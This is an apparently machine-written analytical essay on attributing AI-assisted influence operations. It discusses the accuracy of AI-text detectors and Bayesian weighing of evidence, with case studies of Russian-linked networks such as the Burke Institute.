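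Operators can also paraphrase AI text to hide its origin. *ARB* cites a test in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the accuracy of trained classifiers by 12 to 13 points. Paid services known as humanizers or bypassers do this too. Adam and colleagues collected 1,000 AI texts that had gone through paraphrasing tools or one of nine such services. GPTZero detected 93.5% of them, Originality 57.3% and Pangram 49.7%. But GPTZero had trained its detector on output from services on the same list. Its result shows that a developer can train a detector to catch a known humanizer, and is weaker evidence of how GPTZero would do on an unfamiliar one.

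Text that a person wrote and AI polished raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether a detector should flag it. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that the field has no consistent definition of what it is trying to detect. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts it tested from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

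Those flags are correct if the question is whether AI was used on the text, but they are false positives if the question is whether a person wrote the article. A flag on the Rudnev article, which ChatGPT edited, could be read either way. GPTZero has a "polished" label meant to distinguish AI-edited text from AI-written text, and in the company's own test the label was correctly applied to 90% of 4,631 AI-edited texts.

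### Short posts in many languages

Much of what influence operations publish is a sentence or two long and not in English, which gives detectors far less evidence to work with. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, built a test that resembles an operator's work. They took 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram. For each one, they had a small Gemma model and a large Qwen model write a message for the same discussion in the same user's style. The AI messages averaged 136 characters.

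The study reports AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI message a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Ready-made detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70. Binoculars scored 0.62 on messages under 50 characters and 0.78 on those over 150. It also did worse on the large model's messages (0.61) than on the small model's (0.73).

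If the scores of human and AI messages follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.70 catches only about 6% of AI messages when it is set to flag 1% of human ones.

Trokhymovych and colleagues then trained detectors on their own data. The best scored 0.97 on held-out messages from the same collection, but only 0.71 on Fox8-23, a set of posts by real Twitter bots that none of the detectors had been trained on. The second score is a better indication of how a detector would perform on a new campaign.

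Detectors have trouble with some languages, whatever the length of the text. Visokay and colleagues tested several detectors on a set that included Russian, Chinese, German and Italian, but not French or Spanish. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI texts, the open Pangram 36% and Binoculars 15%. The AI texts came from 2023 models, so newer ones might give different results. *Luminol-AIDetect* compared detectors across 18 languages and found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT largely failed, especially on scripts such as Cyrillic, Arabic and Chinese. Both detectors split words in those scripts into many small fragments, which makes the probabilities they use unstable.

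Adam and colleagues report much better results for GPTZero, which caught 97.6% of AI texts across 24 languages with practically no false positives. Those texts came from collections of web and news writing, so the test is weak evidence of how GPTZero performs on one-line comments. Originality caught a similar share but wrongly flagged about 15% of the human texts, a rate calculated from the same table.

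### People as detectors

Some people can spot AI text about as well as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles from a set of 300. Half came from American publications, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro generated the other half from the same headlines. Four freelancers who seldom used chatbots, or never used them for writing, judged 60 of the articles. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

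Five others, who often used chatbots for writing, judged all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong on one and flagged none of the 150 human articles as AI-generated. For the last 30 AI articles, the researchers asked the five to list the giveaways they looked for, then told o1-pro to avoid them all. The majority still caught all 30.

Individual readers were less reliable than the group. One of the five caught none of those 30 articles because o1-pro's slang and contractions seemed human to that reader. Another wrongly flagged 9 of 30 human articles in an earlier round. An attribution based on one experienced reader's impression is therefore weak, even if one based on a panel of five would be strong. Panels are also expensive. At the study's rate of $2 per reader per article, it would cost about $26,000 to have five readers judge the 2,646 French articles that Icard and colleagues collected.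 The study also didn't test readers on French text.

This study's comparison with software is out of date. Pangram matched the panel, while GPTZero caught only 47% of the final set. GPTZero objects that the researchers used its January 2025 version without saying so in the paper. The complaint is fair, and it applies to every figure in this field, because an error rate belongs to one version of a detector tested on the output of particular models.

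### Images, audio and video

Detectors for pictures, voices and video are mostly trained classifiers as well. They look for traces of the generating process, such as unusual noise patterns, and those traces fade when a platform compresses or resizes a file. Tests on unprocessed files can therefore overstate the detectors' accuracy.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on material that had circulated in 2024, most of it on social media. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Since guessing scores 0.5, halving a nearly perfect AUC leaves a detector little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic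 analysts. These numbers are out of date because both generators and detectors have changed, but the gap between laboratory files and circulating ones is still a good reason to distrust an error rate that a vendor measured on its own material.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The probability that a flagged post is AI-generated depends on the base rate, the share of AI posts among those the analyst tested. The 1% false positive rate alone does not make that probability 99%.

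Suppose a detector screens 10,000 posts, of which 100 are AI-generated. It flags 80 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 human posts. Only 80 of the 179 flagged posts, or 45%, are AI-generated.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any base rate. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

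The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 80% ÷ 1% = 80. If a tenth of the posts are AI-generated, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 80 gives odds of 80 to 9, so the probability that a flagged post is AI-generated is 80/89, or 90%. If one post in a hundred is AI-generated, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 80 gives 80 to 99, a probability of 45%.

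The table keeps the detection rate at 80% and varies the other two numbers.

| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Flagged post is AI, if 10% of posts are | Flagged post is AI, if 1% of posts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 99% | 89% |
| 1% | 80 | 90% | 45% |
| 5% | 16 | 64% | 14% |
| 28.5% | 2.8 | 24% | 3% |

The last row uses the false-positive rate of the open version of Pangram on bilingual pages. At that rate, if AI posts are rare, 97 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

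A negative result also has a likelihood ratio. The detector misses 20% of AI posts and clears 99% of human ones, so the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.2. If half of a campaign's posts are AI-generated, a post the detector clears still has a 17% chance of being AI-generated.

Analysts seldom know the base rate, but they can often narrow it down. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 33% for English-only pages, 17% for pages without English and 6% for American government sites. How the analyst chose the posts matters even more. The base rate is high among posts by accounts that already share a script with a banned ChatGPT user. It is probably low when someone runs every post under a popular hashtag through a detector and publishes the most suspicious ones.

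The same figures limit how strongly AI text on a website can indicate who runs it. If every page of a propaganda network contained AI text and 24% of ordinary pages did, finding AI text on a page would multiply the odds that it belongs to the network by about 4. In 2021, when far fewer ordinary pages contained AI text, the factor would have been many times higher.

How much evidence a second detector adds depends on whether it makes the same errors as the first. If two detectors each have a likelihood ratio of 80 and their errors are unrelated, two flags together have a ratio of 80 × 80, or 6,400. If they always make the same mistakes, the ratio stays at 80. Visokay and colleagues tested this on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. The open Pangram detector and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 of them, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated, so a second flag on human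 text was new evidence. The open and commercial Pangram detectors, however, tended to miss the same AI texts. The commercial one missed 36% of the AI texts that the open one had missed, but only 4% of those the open one had caught. A second negative from the same company's detector is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

### Estimating the AI share of a campaign

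An analyst who can't be sure about any single post may still be able to say a good deal about a thousand of them. The flagged posts are a mixture of AI posts that the detector caught and human posts that it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = AI share × detection rate + (1 − AI share) × false positive rate

Solving for the AI share gives:

AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

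Suppose the detector from the earlier example flags 45% of a campaign's posts. The estimated share of AI-generated posts is (45 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or 56%. If the false positive rate is really 5%, not the 1% the analyst assumed, the estimate is (45 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 53%. The estimate hardly changes because human posts can account for only a few of the 45 percentage points.

If the detector flags 4% of the posts, the estimated AI share with a 1% false positive rate is 3 ÷ 79, or about 4%. With a 5% false positive rate, human posts alone would produce more flags than the analyst found, and the estimate falls to zero. A 4% flagged share is therefore very weak evidence that AI made "some" of a campaign's posts.

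The detection rate is the bigger worry in the first case. If the operators use a new model and the detector catches only half of its posts, a 45% flag rate implies an AI share of 44 ÷ 49, or 90%. If it catches all of them, the share is 44%. The analyst can therefore be fairly sure that AI made at least four in ten posts, but much less sure how far above that the true share is.

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to the whole web, with separate error rates for different languages, text lengths and kinds of site. Without it, the detector classified a substantial share of pages as AI-generated even before late 2022, when there can have been hardly any.

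Pooling also helps with a single account. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all posts by each user. On the Twitter bots in Fox8-23, the AUC of one of their detectors rose from 0.72 for single posts to 0.99 for accounts, and 20 posts per account were enough for 0.97. These bots were easy cases, since researchers had found them through posts that exposed them as bots.

Averaging across an account's posts works even with a weak detector. A detector that catches 30% of AI posts and flags 5% of human ones has a likelihood ratio of 6 for a flagged post and 70 ÷ 95, or 0.74, for an unflagged one. If it flags 6 of an account's 20 posts, the combined ratio is 6⁶ × 0.74¹⁴, or about 650, which would raise a base rate of 1% to a probability of 87%.

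The multiplication is valid only if the detector's errors on different posts are independent, but its errors on posts by the same person are related. If a man writes such plain, repetitive English that the detector flags 30% of his posts, the expected result is six flags in 20 posts, the same as for the AI account. The likelihood ratio for telling him apart from a bot is therefore 1, and collecting another 200 of his posts would not change it.

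False positives are a realistic danger with influence operations. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) explains that detectors based on perplexity tend to flag texts with simple, predictable vocabulary. Geng and Poibeau cite experiments in which some detectors were biased against non-native English writers. Paid commenters who write in a second language from the same talking points fit both descriptions, so a detector could wrongly flag much of what they post.

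Shared errors make the campaign estimate less precise than the number of posts suggests. With 1,000 unrelated posts, the margin of error on the 56% estimate is about 4 points either way. Suppose instead the posts come from 20 accounts with 50 each, and the detector's results for posts from the same account have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides the number of posts by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2, or 10.8. The 1,000 posts are then only as informative as about 93 unrelated ones, and the margin grows to about 13 points.

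They can also make the estimate wrong on average, and analyzing more posts doesn't correct this. If the detector flags 28.5% of the human-written posts in this campaign, as the open Pangram did with bilingual pages, then 45% flagged implies an AI share of 32%. Using the 1% false positive rate from the vendor's website would give 56%.

The remedy is to measure the false positive rate on text by people who write like the suspects. Visokay and colleagues did this for websites, using pages from before 2022. For a campaign, an analyst can use the network's own posts from before ChatGPT, if the accounts are old enough. Otherwise the closest substitute is posts of similar length by genuine users in the same language and on the same platform, ideally including people who write it as a second language. If the detector flags 3% of the comparison posts and 45% of the campaign's, the analyst has good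 evidence of AI use. The same 45% would be only weak evidence if the detector also flagged 40% of the comparison posts.

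## Evidence about operators and sponsors

A detector can help to establish that AI wrote a campaign's posts, but it can't identify who published them or paid for the work. Investigators need other evidence for that, and several organisations, including Microsoft, now sort this evidence with a framework that two researchers published in 2022.

### The evidence matrix

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) introduced the division of evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types. Technical evidence consists of the digital traces an operator leaves, such as the address of a website's server. Behavioural evidence is how the operators work, such as when their accounts post and which other accounts they repost. Contextual evidence covers the content itself, its language and the political situation, including who stands to gain. Each type can come from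 open, company-held or classified sources, which gives nine combinations.

| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Two websites share a server address and a Google Analytics code | Several websites publish the same made-up story, word for word, at the same time | An article about Germany contains a literal translation from a Slavic language |
| Company data | The platform knows which device and internet address opened an account | Operators post in closed groups or try to get round security checks | A new network resembles one that the platform removed earlier |
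| Classified | An agency intercepts signals or obtains company data by warrant | An informant or a money trail connects the people who run the accounts | An agency has a secret assessment of a foreign government's aims |

Pamment and Smith published the framework four months before ChatGPT came out, so they did not have AI companies' logs in mind. These logs belong in the middle row. The account details are technical evidence, and the prompts are unusually direct behavioural evidence because operators describe their tasks in them.

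The original matrix also has a fourth column, for legal and ethical questions such as whether naming someone is lawful, proportionate and politically wise. These questions affect the wording of a public attribution but have no bearing on who ran the operation. Platforms often blame "individuals associated with" a government or party, and a reader can't tell whether the company lacked evidence for a stronger claim or preferred a safer phrase. Pamment and Smith also cite reports that the EU's diplomatic service toned down a 2020 report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing.

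One review examined the evidence used in 59 reports from 24 organisations. Investigators analysed the political context in 83% of the reports, but checked who owned a website's domain in only 15%. Only 19 reports contained an original attribution. Another 26 repeated somebody else's, ten added evidence to somebody else's, and four contained none. The borrowed attributions often came from social media companies, which did not share their technical data. In one case, the research company Graphika wrote that it could not verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. When a platform and a think tank blame the same government for the same network, the think tank may therefore have little evidence of its own.

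Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) describes how the company's threat analysts adapted the matrix. They kept the three types of evidence but dropped the legal and ethical column and the classified row. Most of their attributions rely on public data alone, although they sometimes add telemetry, the technical data that Microsoft's products send back to the company. They state the result in the probability language of the US intelligence agencies. Dropping the classified row makes sense for a company that has no informants or wiretaps, but those are the sources most likely to reveal who gave an order. Analysts who use Microsoft's version can therefore usually say more about the people running the accounts than about their sponsor.

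### Testing the matrix on Russian campaigns

In January 2026 Smith and colleagues, who include both creators of the matrix, applied it to Russian campaigns about Ukraine. They concluded that a high-confidence attribution needs at least two types of independent evidence and a clear statement of what is missing. They also made financial evidence its own category within technical evidence. Records of payments, advertising accounts and cryptocurrency wallets often provide the strongest link to whoever controls an operation, but investigators rarely get them without help from a company or the police.

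The website of the Foundation for Combating Repression, which Prigozhin founded, shows how easily weak evidence can look strong when an analyst lists a lot of it. Somebody registered the domain anonymously through a Russian company, the site shares a server address with about 1,700 others, and it uses free security certificates. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that each of these features is common among harmless sites, but argue that together they raise confidence that the site belongs to a coordinated operation. They probably raise it very little, because a small Russian charity with a tight budget might well make all the same choices. Almost all the support for that conclusion comes from the foundation's known link to Prigozhin.

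The most detailed case covers posts from the second half of 2023 that accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption. Smith and colleagues picked out 86 clusters that they considered pro-Kremlin from about 130,000 posts on the subject. In a subset of 50 clusters, they found Telegram channels reposting the same material within one to three minutes of each other. In another incident, 11 accounts posted 19 identical or nearly identical comments under Ukrainian news pages, and the comments matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. Although Smith and colleagues had no records of payments or contracts, they concluded with high confidence that the campaign was somewhere between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated".

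The evidence that people coordinated the posts is good, but the evidence of state involvement is weaker than the rating suggests. The analysts had selected the 86 clusters partly because their messages matched Kremlin propaganda, so the same match can't also count as evidence of who was behind them. The clusters came from hundreds of sources over six months and need not have had a single organiser. "Coordinated" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that accounts post in step or that a government manages the people who run them. Reposts a minute apart show that the accounts worked together, but private enthusiasts could do that too.

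### Degrees of state responsibility

"Shaped" and "coordinated" are steps on Healey's scale for cyberattacks. Smith and colleagues worked out what evidence an analyst would need to place an influence operation on each step. The two lowest steps describe governments that forbid an attack and help to stop it, and governments that would like to but lack the means. These two don't apply well to influence operations, because a democracy can outlaw hacking but can't outlaw misleading political speech without restricting free expression. The table shows the other eight.

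| Step | What the government does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the operation and takes no action | Officials knew about it |
| Encouraged | Supports it as a matter of policy without controlling it | Officials endorse or repeat its messages |
| Shaped | Gives some informal help | Operators and officials correspond or sit on the same boards, and the messages change when the official line does |
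| Coordinated | Coordinates outside operators and supports them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information or technical help |
| Ordered | Has outsiders run the operation on its behalf | Instructions from officials, usually with substantial support |
| Rogue-conducted | Doesn't know or approve, but some of its officials run the operation | Proof that officials took part and that nobody had authorised it |
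| Executed, integrated | Controls the operation directly, with its own staff and resources | Proof that government staff did the work |

In most public cases, the main evidence of a government's role is that the campaign's messages match the government's. Such agreement is likely at almost every level of government involvement, so it doesn't show how involved the government was. A patriotic volunteer, a businessman hoping for a state contract and an agency with a signed order might all publish the same article about Ukraine. Even if a campaign changes its message on the same day as the Kremlin, the operators may just be following the news. Contracts, payments and internal messages are better evidence because a volunteer wouldn't have them.

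The case of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations company under American, British and EU sanctions, shows how documents can help identify an operator. A fake news video claimed that President Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai. It got millions of views before and after others showed that it was false, but its makers were harder to identify. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, documents leaked from a chat system used by agency and Kremlin staff later linked the story to the agency. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) describes leaked correspondence between the agency and Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in President Putin's office. If the documents are genuine, the agency's relationship with the Kremlin was "coordinated" or higher.

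Leaked documents can also be forged or selectively released. Contractors have reason to exaggerate to their clients, as Dark Clark's operators did, so a contractor's report is better evidence of who the client was than of what the contractor achieved.

### What AI changes

Language mistakes used to be an easy clue to a foreign operator, and their absence was mild evidence against one. Suppose that 60% of the English-language accounts run by foreign operators once contained obvious mistakes, compared with 5% of accounts run by native speakers. An account without them then had a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 95, or 0.42, for a foreign operator. If AI reduces the foreign operators' rate to 5%, the ratio becomes 1 and good English is no longer evidence either way.

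AI also makes it easy to imitate another country's style. A chatbot can supply convincing American slang, which once required someone who knew it, or write English with the missing articles typical of a Russian speaker. Because anyone can now easily plant such mistakes, they are weaker evidence than they were.

However, operators who use a commercial chatbot to remove traces of their native language leave the AI company a record of what they asked it to remove. They would leave no such record if they paid a native speaker to correct the text, or if they ran their own model, as CopyCop's operators apparently do.

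Other kinds of evidence have held up better than language. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), every covert influence network it describes used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. Meta's investigators still found the networks through the accounts' behaviour, technical traces and connections with each other, and they conclude that these methods remain effective against operations that use AI. That is probably true of networks like these, but Meta can count only the ones it caught, so a network that hid its behaviour as well as its language would be missing from the figures.

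### False flags

Microsoft's analysts warn that governments have run false-flag influence operations, which are designed to make people blame somebody else. They add that several countries often have similar priorities, so motive is a poor guide to who is responsible even when nobody is trying to shift the blame.

In May 2025, vandals daubed green paint on synagogues, a kosher restaurant and the Holocaust museum in Paris. Blau found an internal report on the operation, which the organisers called "Green Synagogues", among the leaked Social Design Agency documents. The organisers had hired people with "an Arab appearance" to simulate a wave of Islamist antisemitism and embarrass the French authorities. An analyst who considered only who might want to attack synagogues would have suspected the people the organisers hoped to frame.

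Even good evidence can leave the sponsor of such an operation uncertain. VSquare, an investigative outlet in Central Europe, reports that three Serbian men were convicted in Serbia of carrying out a provocation that the same leak covers. According to the verdicts, "structures of the intelligence service of the Russian Federation" had directed them. The leaked documents, however, point to the Social Design Agency and to officials in Russia's Presidential Administration. Both accounts could be right if the agency and an intelligence service worked together. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, from the newsletter gnidaproject, describes possible signs in the leak that the GRU and the Presidential Administration coordinated to some degree.

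Anyone can copy another group's slogans, and with AI they can copy its language too. Faking a payment trail that implicates the group is much harder, because it may require access to the group's accounts.

### Contractors with several clients

Analysts can also correctly identify a contractor as the operator and then wrongly assume that it has only one sponsor. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed a network of 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts linked to individuals in Israel. The operators ran main accounts that posed as local news sources, activists and religious groups. They used clusters of automated accounts to post AI-written comments that would make the main accounts look popular, a method they called "Mother-Child".

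The network criticised candidates before France's municipal elections, posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon, and attacked the governments of Iran and Angola. Meta judged that it was probably an influence-for-hire operation with several separate clients. An analyst who assumed a single sponsor would have had to find one government that wanted all of this, and Israel would have been the obvious but possibly wrong candidate.

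A shared contractor can be useful evidence that two operations are connected. Meta found that Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign known for imitating Western news sites, had outsourced work to the same contractor as another Russian network, run by ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded. The evidence is stronger when the contractor has fewer other clients. Two campaigns that share a freelancer with three customers are much more likely to be connected than two that share a web host with a thousand.

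Operators and sponsors may also be in different countries. Meta traced another network to France and Spain, where freelancers were probably working for Russians who wanted to hide its origin. The sponsor is publicly known in the case of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that published more than 100 AI-written articles in its first month. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search* reports that Piro, an American advertising firm, runs the institute and that Israel pays for it. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* mentions a small disclaimer at the bottom of the site. Tracing only the operators would have led an analyst to the United States.

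Journalists sometimes learn about contractors by posing as customers. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes how three undercover reporters discussed delaying an election in Chad with Team Jorge, a group that sold election interference. The reporters never hired the group. Such reporting can reveal what a contractor offers, but it is weaker evidence about past clients because a salesman has an incentive to exaggerate.

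### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's August 2026 investigation of the Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank, produced good evidence about the operators and much less about their sponsor.

The clearest evidence came from ChatGPT's logs. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. Russian prompts alone would not place them in Russia, since many Israelis speak Russian. But ChatGPT is available in Israel, so a Russian speaker there would not need a VPN to use it. OpenAI published no technical data placing the accounts in Russia, so outsiders have to take its "very likely" judgment partly on trust.

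The instruction to hide Russian traces worked only on text that went through ChatGPT. OpenAI believes another tool machine-translated the article with the phrase "Svetofor coalition" from a Slavic language. One user had ChatGPT make a logo for a Telegram channel called American Observer, whose profile offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A forger trying to incriminate Russia would probably have chosen something easier to notice than one odd word in an article about German politics, although somebody could have planted these mistakes.

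One of the copied articles on the Burke Institute's website was a migration study by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank. The Burke Institute published it under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, perhaps because one of the real researchers is called Kate Hooper. Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, found that Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, did not know the institute had listed him as an expert until journalists contacted him. These findings are strong evidence that the institute deceived its readers, but people in any country could have done it.

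The content is only weak evidence of a Russian sponsor. The institute's reports attacked France, Germany and the EU, and one ChatGPT user wrote German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and called for better relations with Russia. The sovereignty index is less one-sided than its reputation. According to Šlerka, it ranks the United States first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth. That still puts Russia above every EU country, and ranking Russia first would have been less believable.

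Meta also attributed the operation to Russia, but not entirely independently. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta removed related accounts after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta could check that information against its own account data, so its agreement adds some support for the attribution, though less than if it had found the network itself. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fake papers by made-up researchers on real academic hosting sites.

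OpenAI named no sponsor. The Social Design Agency is a possible one because the institute resembles one of its leaked plans. Blau describes a proposal for a research institute in Haifa with three Israeli founders. It would publish dozens of papers, studies and videos a month and give the media a "reputable source" to quote. The agency budgeted 8.8 million rubles (about $125,000) for the first six months, plus about 3 million rubles a month for content and promotion. Blau found no sign in the leaked documents that anyone had set up the proposed institute.

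The resemblance makes the agency only slightly more plausible as a sponsor. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the agency planned a network of phoney think tanks and reference sites. But the operators of Dark Clark, who had possible links to a different organisation, Politology, used the same method. If several Russian groups set up fake institutes, finding one doesn't show which group was responsible.

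People in Israel may have submitted articles and attended conferences on the institute's behalf. If so, they may have known what they were part of, or they may have taken the work in good faith, as Dark Clark's researchers in Latin America did.

The institute could also be a real but dishonest Israeli organisation that hired a promoter in Russia. The fake expert list doesn't rule this out, because a real organisation can also lie about its staff. One of the ChatGPT users also worked on Telegram channels aimed at five countries, but a contractor with several clients would do the same. The institute's own statement doesn't help much because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, it is unsigned and the institute lists no founder or leader. Payment records could help settle the question by showing whether money went from Russia to Israel or the other way.

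## Combining the evidence into one probability

Bayes' rule, which turns a detector's flag into a probability, works the same way for server traces, language mistakes and payment records.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a campaign's operators work in country X. A fifth of similar campaigns in the past came from there, so she starts with odds of 1 to 4. She then finds three clues:

- One account shares a phone number with a network that a platform had traced to X (likelihood ratio 10).
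- The articles repeat phrases from X's state media (likelihood ratio 3).
- The campaign attacks a government that X is in dispute with (likelihood ratio 2).

The odds become 10 × 3 × 2 to 4, or 60 to 4, which is a probability of 94%.

The 94% estimate is too high if she found the campaign by searching for X's propaganda phrases in countries that X is in dispute with. Every campaign in her search results has both features, whoever runs it. If her figure of a fifth comes from earlier searches of the same kind, it already reflects both features, and only the phone number is new evidence. The odds are then 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. She could count all three clues if she started from campaigns of every kind, but X's share of those would probably be lower than a fifth.

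The starting odds can also mislead her if she has no past cases to count. *ARCANE* (2026), a method for linking cyberattacks to known attackers, initially treats every actor on its list as equally likely. If she does the same with five countries, the odds for X start at 1 to 4. Adding five implausible countries lowers them to 1 to 9, and the same three clues then give a probability of 87% instead of 94%, although she has learned nothing new.

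### Clues that depend on each other

Two clues can also overlap only partly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which studies how language models combine reports, gives the probability that two related sources are both right. From that, we can work out how much their agreement is worth when they choose between two countries:

combined ratio = (r² + c × r × (1 − r)) ÷ ((1 − r)² + c × r × (1 − r))

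Here r is how often each source is right, and c is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a platform and a think tank are each right 75% of the time, so either one alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. As with two detectors, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9, the product of the two, only if their errors are unrelated. If the think tank repeats the platform's conclusion, the ratio is no more than 3. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 4.2.

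Ignoring dependence can also make the evidence look too weak. In a DNA example in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025), multiplying the ratios for separate genetic markers gave 163, while the exact calculation gave 302. The same can happen with influence operations, because two features that are each common among harmless accounts may rarely occur together in the same harmless account.

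Very strong clues need another correction, for the chance that somebody forged them. Suppose investigators search a contractor's files and find a contract with a government. If the contract exists, they are almost sure to find it, and if forgery were impossible, the find would have a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A 1% chance that somebody planted a fake would cut that ratio to about 90, but would cut a ratio of 3 only to 2.9. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in criminal investigations, makes the general point that such doubts matter little for weak clues, which can add up to a strong case. Weak clues add up this way only if they are independent.

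### How certainty shrinks along a chain of claims

So far the analyst has asked only which country the operators work in. To say that a government directed them, she has to make further claims, and each one adds a chance of being wrong.

| Claim | Probability if the claims above are true | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| The operators work in country X | 96% | 96% |
| They work for a state contractor | 80% | 77% |
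| The government directed this campaign | 70% | 54% |

Each step looks likely, but the whole chain is only slightly more likely than not. For the chain to reach 90%, each step would need a probability of about 96.5%.

The calculation also shows which evidence is worth looking for. If the analyst became certain of the country, the total would rise from 54% to 56%. If she found messages that raised the probability of the last step from 70% to 90%, the total would rise to 69%. More server data would therefore help her much less than one good document about the client.

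The 54% covers only government direction through a contractor. There is also a 19% chance that the operators work in X but not for a state contractor. If government employees following orders account for a quarter of that 19%, the probability of government direction by either route is 59%.

Forensic scientists also have to separate claims like these. A shoe mark may show which shoe made it, but not necessarily what the wearer was doing or whether that was a crime. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), experts should make clear which of these questions their findings address.

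### Comparing rival sponsors

A likelihood ratio compares a claim with an alternative, so its value depends on the alternative. Fluent Persian is good evidence that an Iranian exile group, rather than a Brazilian spammer, ran an operation, but it does little to distinguish the group from a government that employs Persian speakers.

Analysts often handle this with analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. They list the possible sponsors, check each clue against all of them, and focus on the clues that fit some sponsors better than others. The list should include more than hostile governments, because a domestic party, an exile group, volunteers, a company working for a client, or a government trying to frame another could run the same campaign. *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes an Israeli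 company that trained government employees in Angola, who launched an influence operation under supervision. An analyst who recognised the company's methods might have blamed Israel for what Angolan officials were doing.

Asking who benefits rarely narrows the list of suspects, since most are on it because they would benefit. *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) tested software that applies rules to evidence about hacks. Given part of the evidence on the hack of Sony Pictures, the software attributed the attack to Iran because of Iran's poor relations with the United States. American agencies had blamed North Korea, which also had poor relations with the United States.

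Some early observers of Endless Mayfly, a network of fake news articles, made a similar mistake. When an article imitating the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* alleged that Saudi Arabia was financing Emmanuel Macron, they suspected Russia, partly because the story resembled earlier Russian operations. Lim, Maynier and colleagues (2019) later collected 135 fake articles on 72 domains for *Burned After Reading*. Of the 118 headlines they could read, 61 concerned Saudi Arabia, and some of the content was bad for Russia's foreign relations. The collection as a whole fit Iran much better.

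The investigators rejected a commercial motive because the sites carried no advertising. A false flag also seemed unlikely, since much of the operation had run for years without exposure, and someone trying to frame Iran would want people to notice. They concluded with moderate confidence that the network was aligned with Iran.

Much of Citizen Lab's own evidence was one clue in several forms. The articles, the invented people who promoted them and the websites that repeated them all took Iran's side, as they would have if an enthusiastic volunteer had run everything. The security company FireEye had a different kind of evidence, phone numbers and registration details that Citizen Lab lacked. Lim explains in *Attributing Endless Mayfly* that the team still could not completely rule out a false flag or a sympathetic third party. An invented woman called Mona typed a Persian letter while chatting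 in Arabic with a critic of Saudi Arabia. That slip distinguishes Iran from Russia better than any headline, but Lim and colleagues left it out of their formal comparison.

### PRISONBREAK

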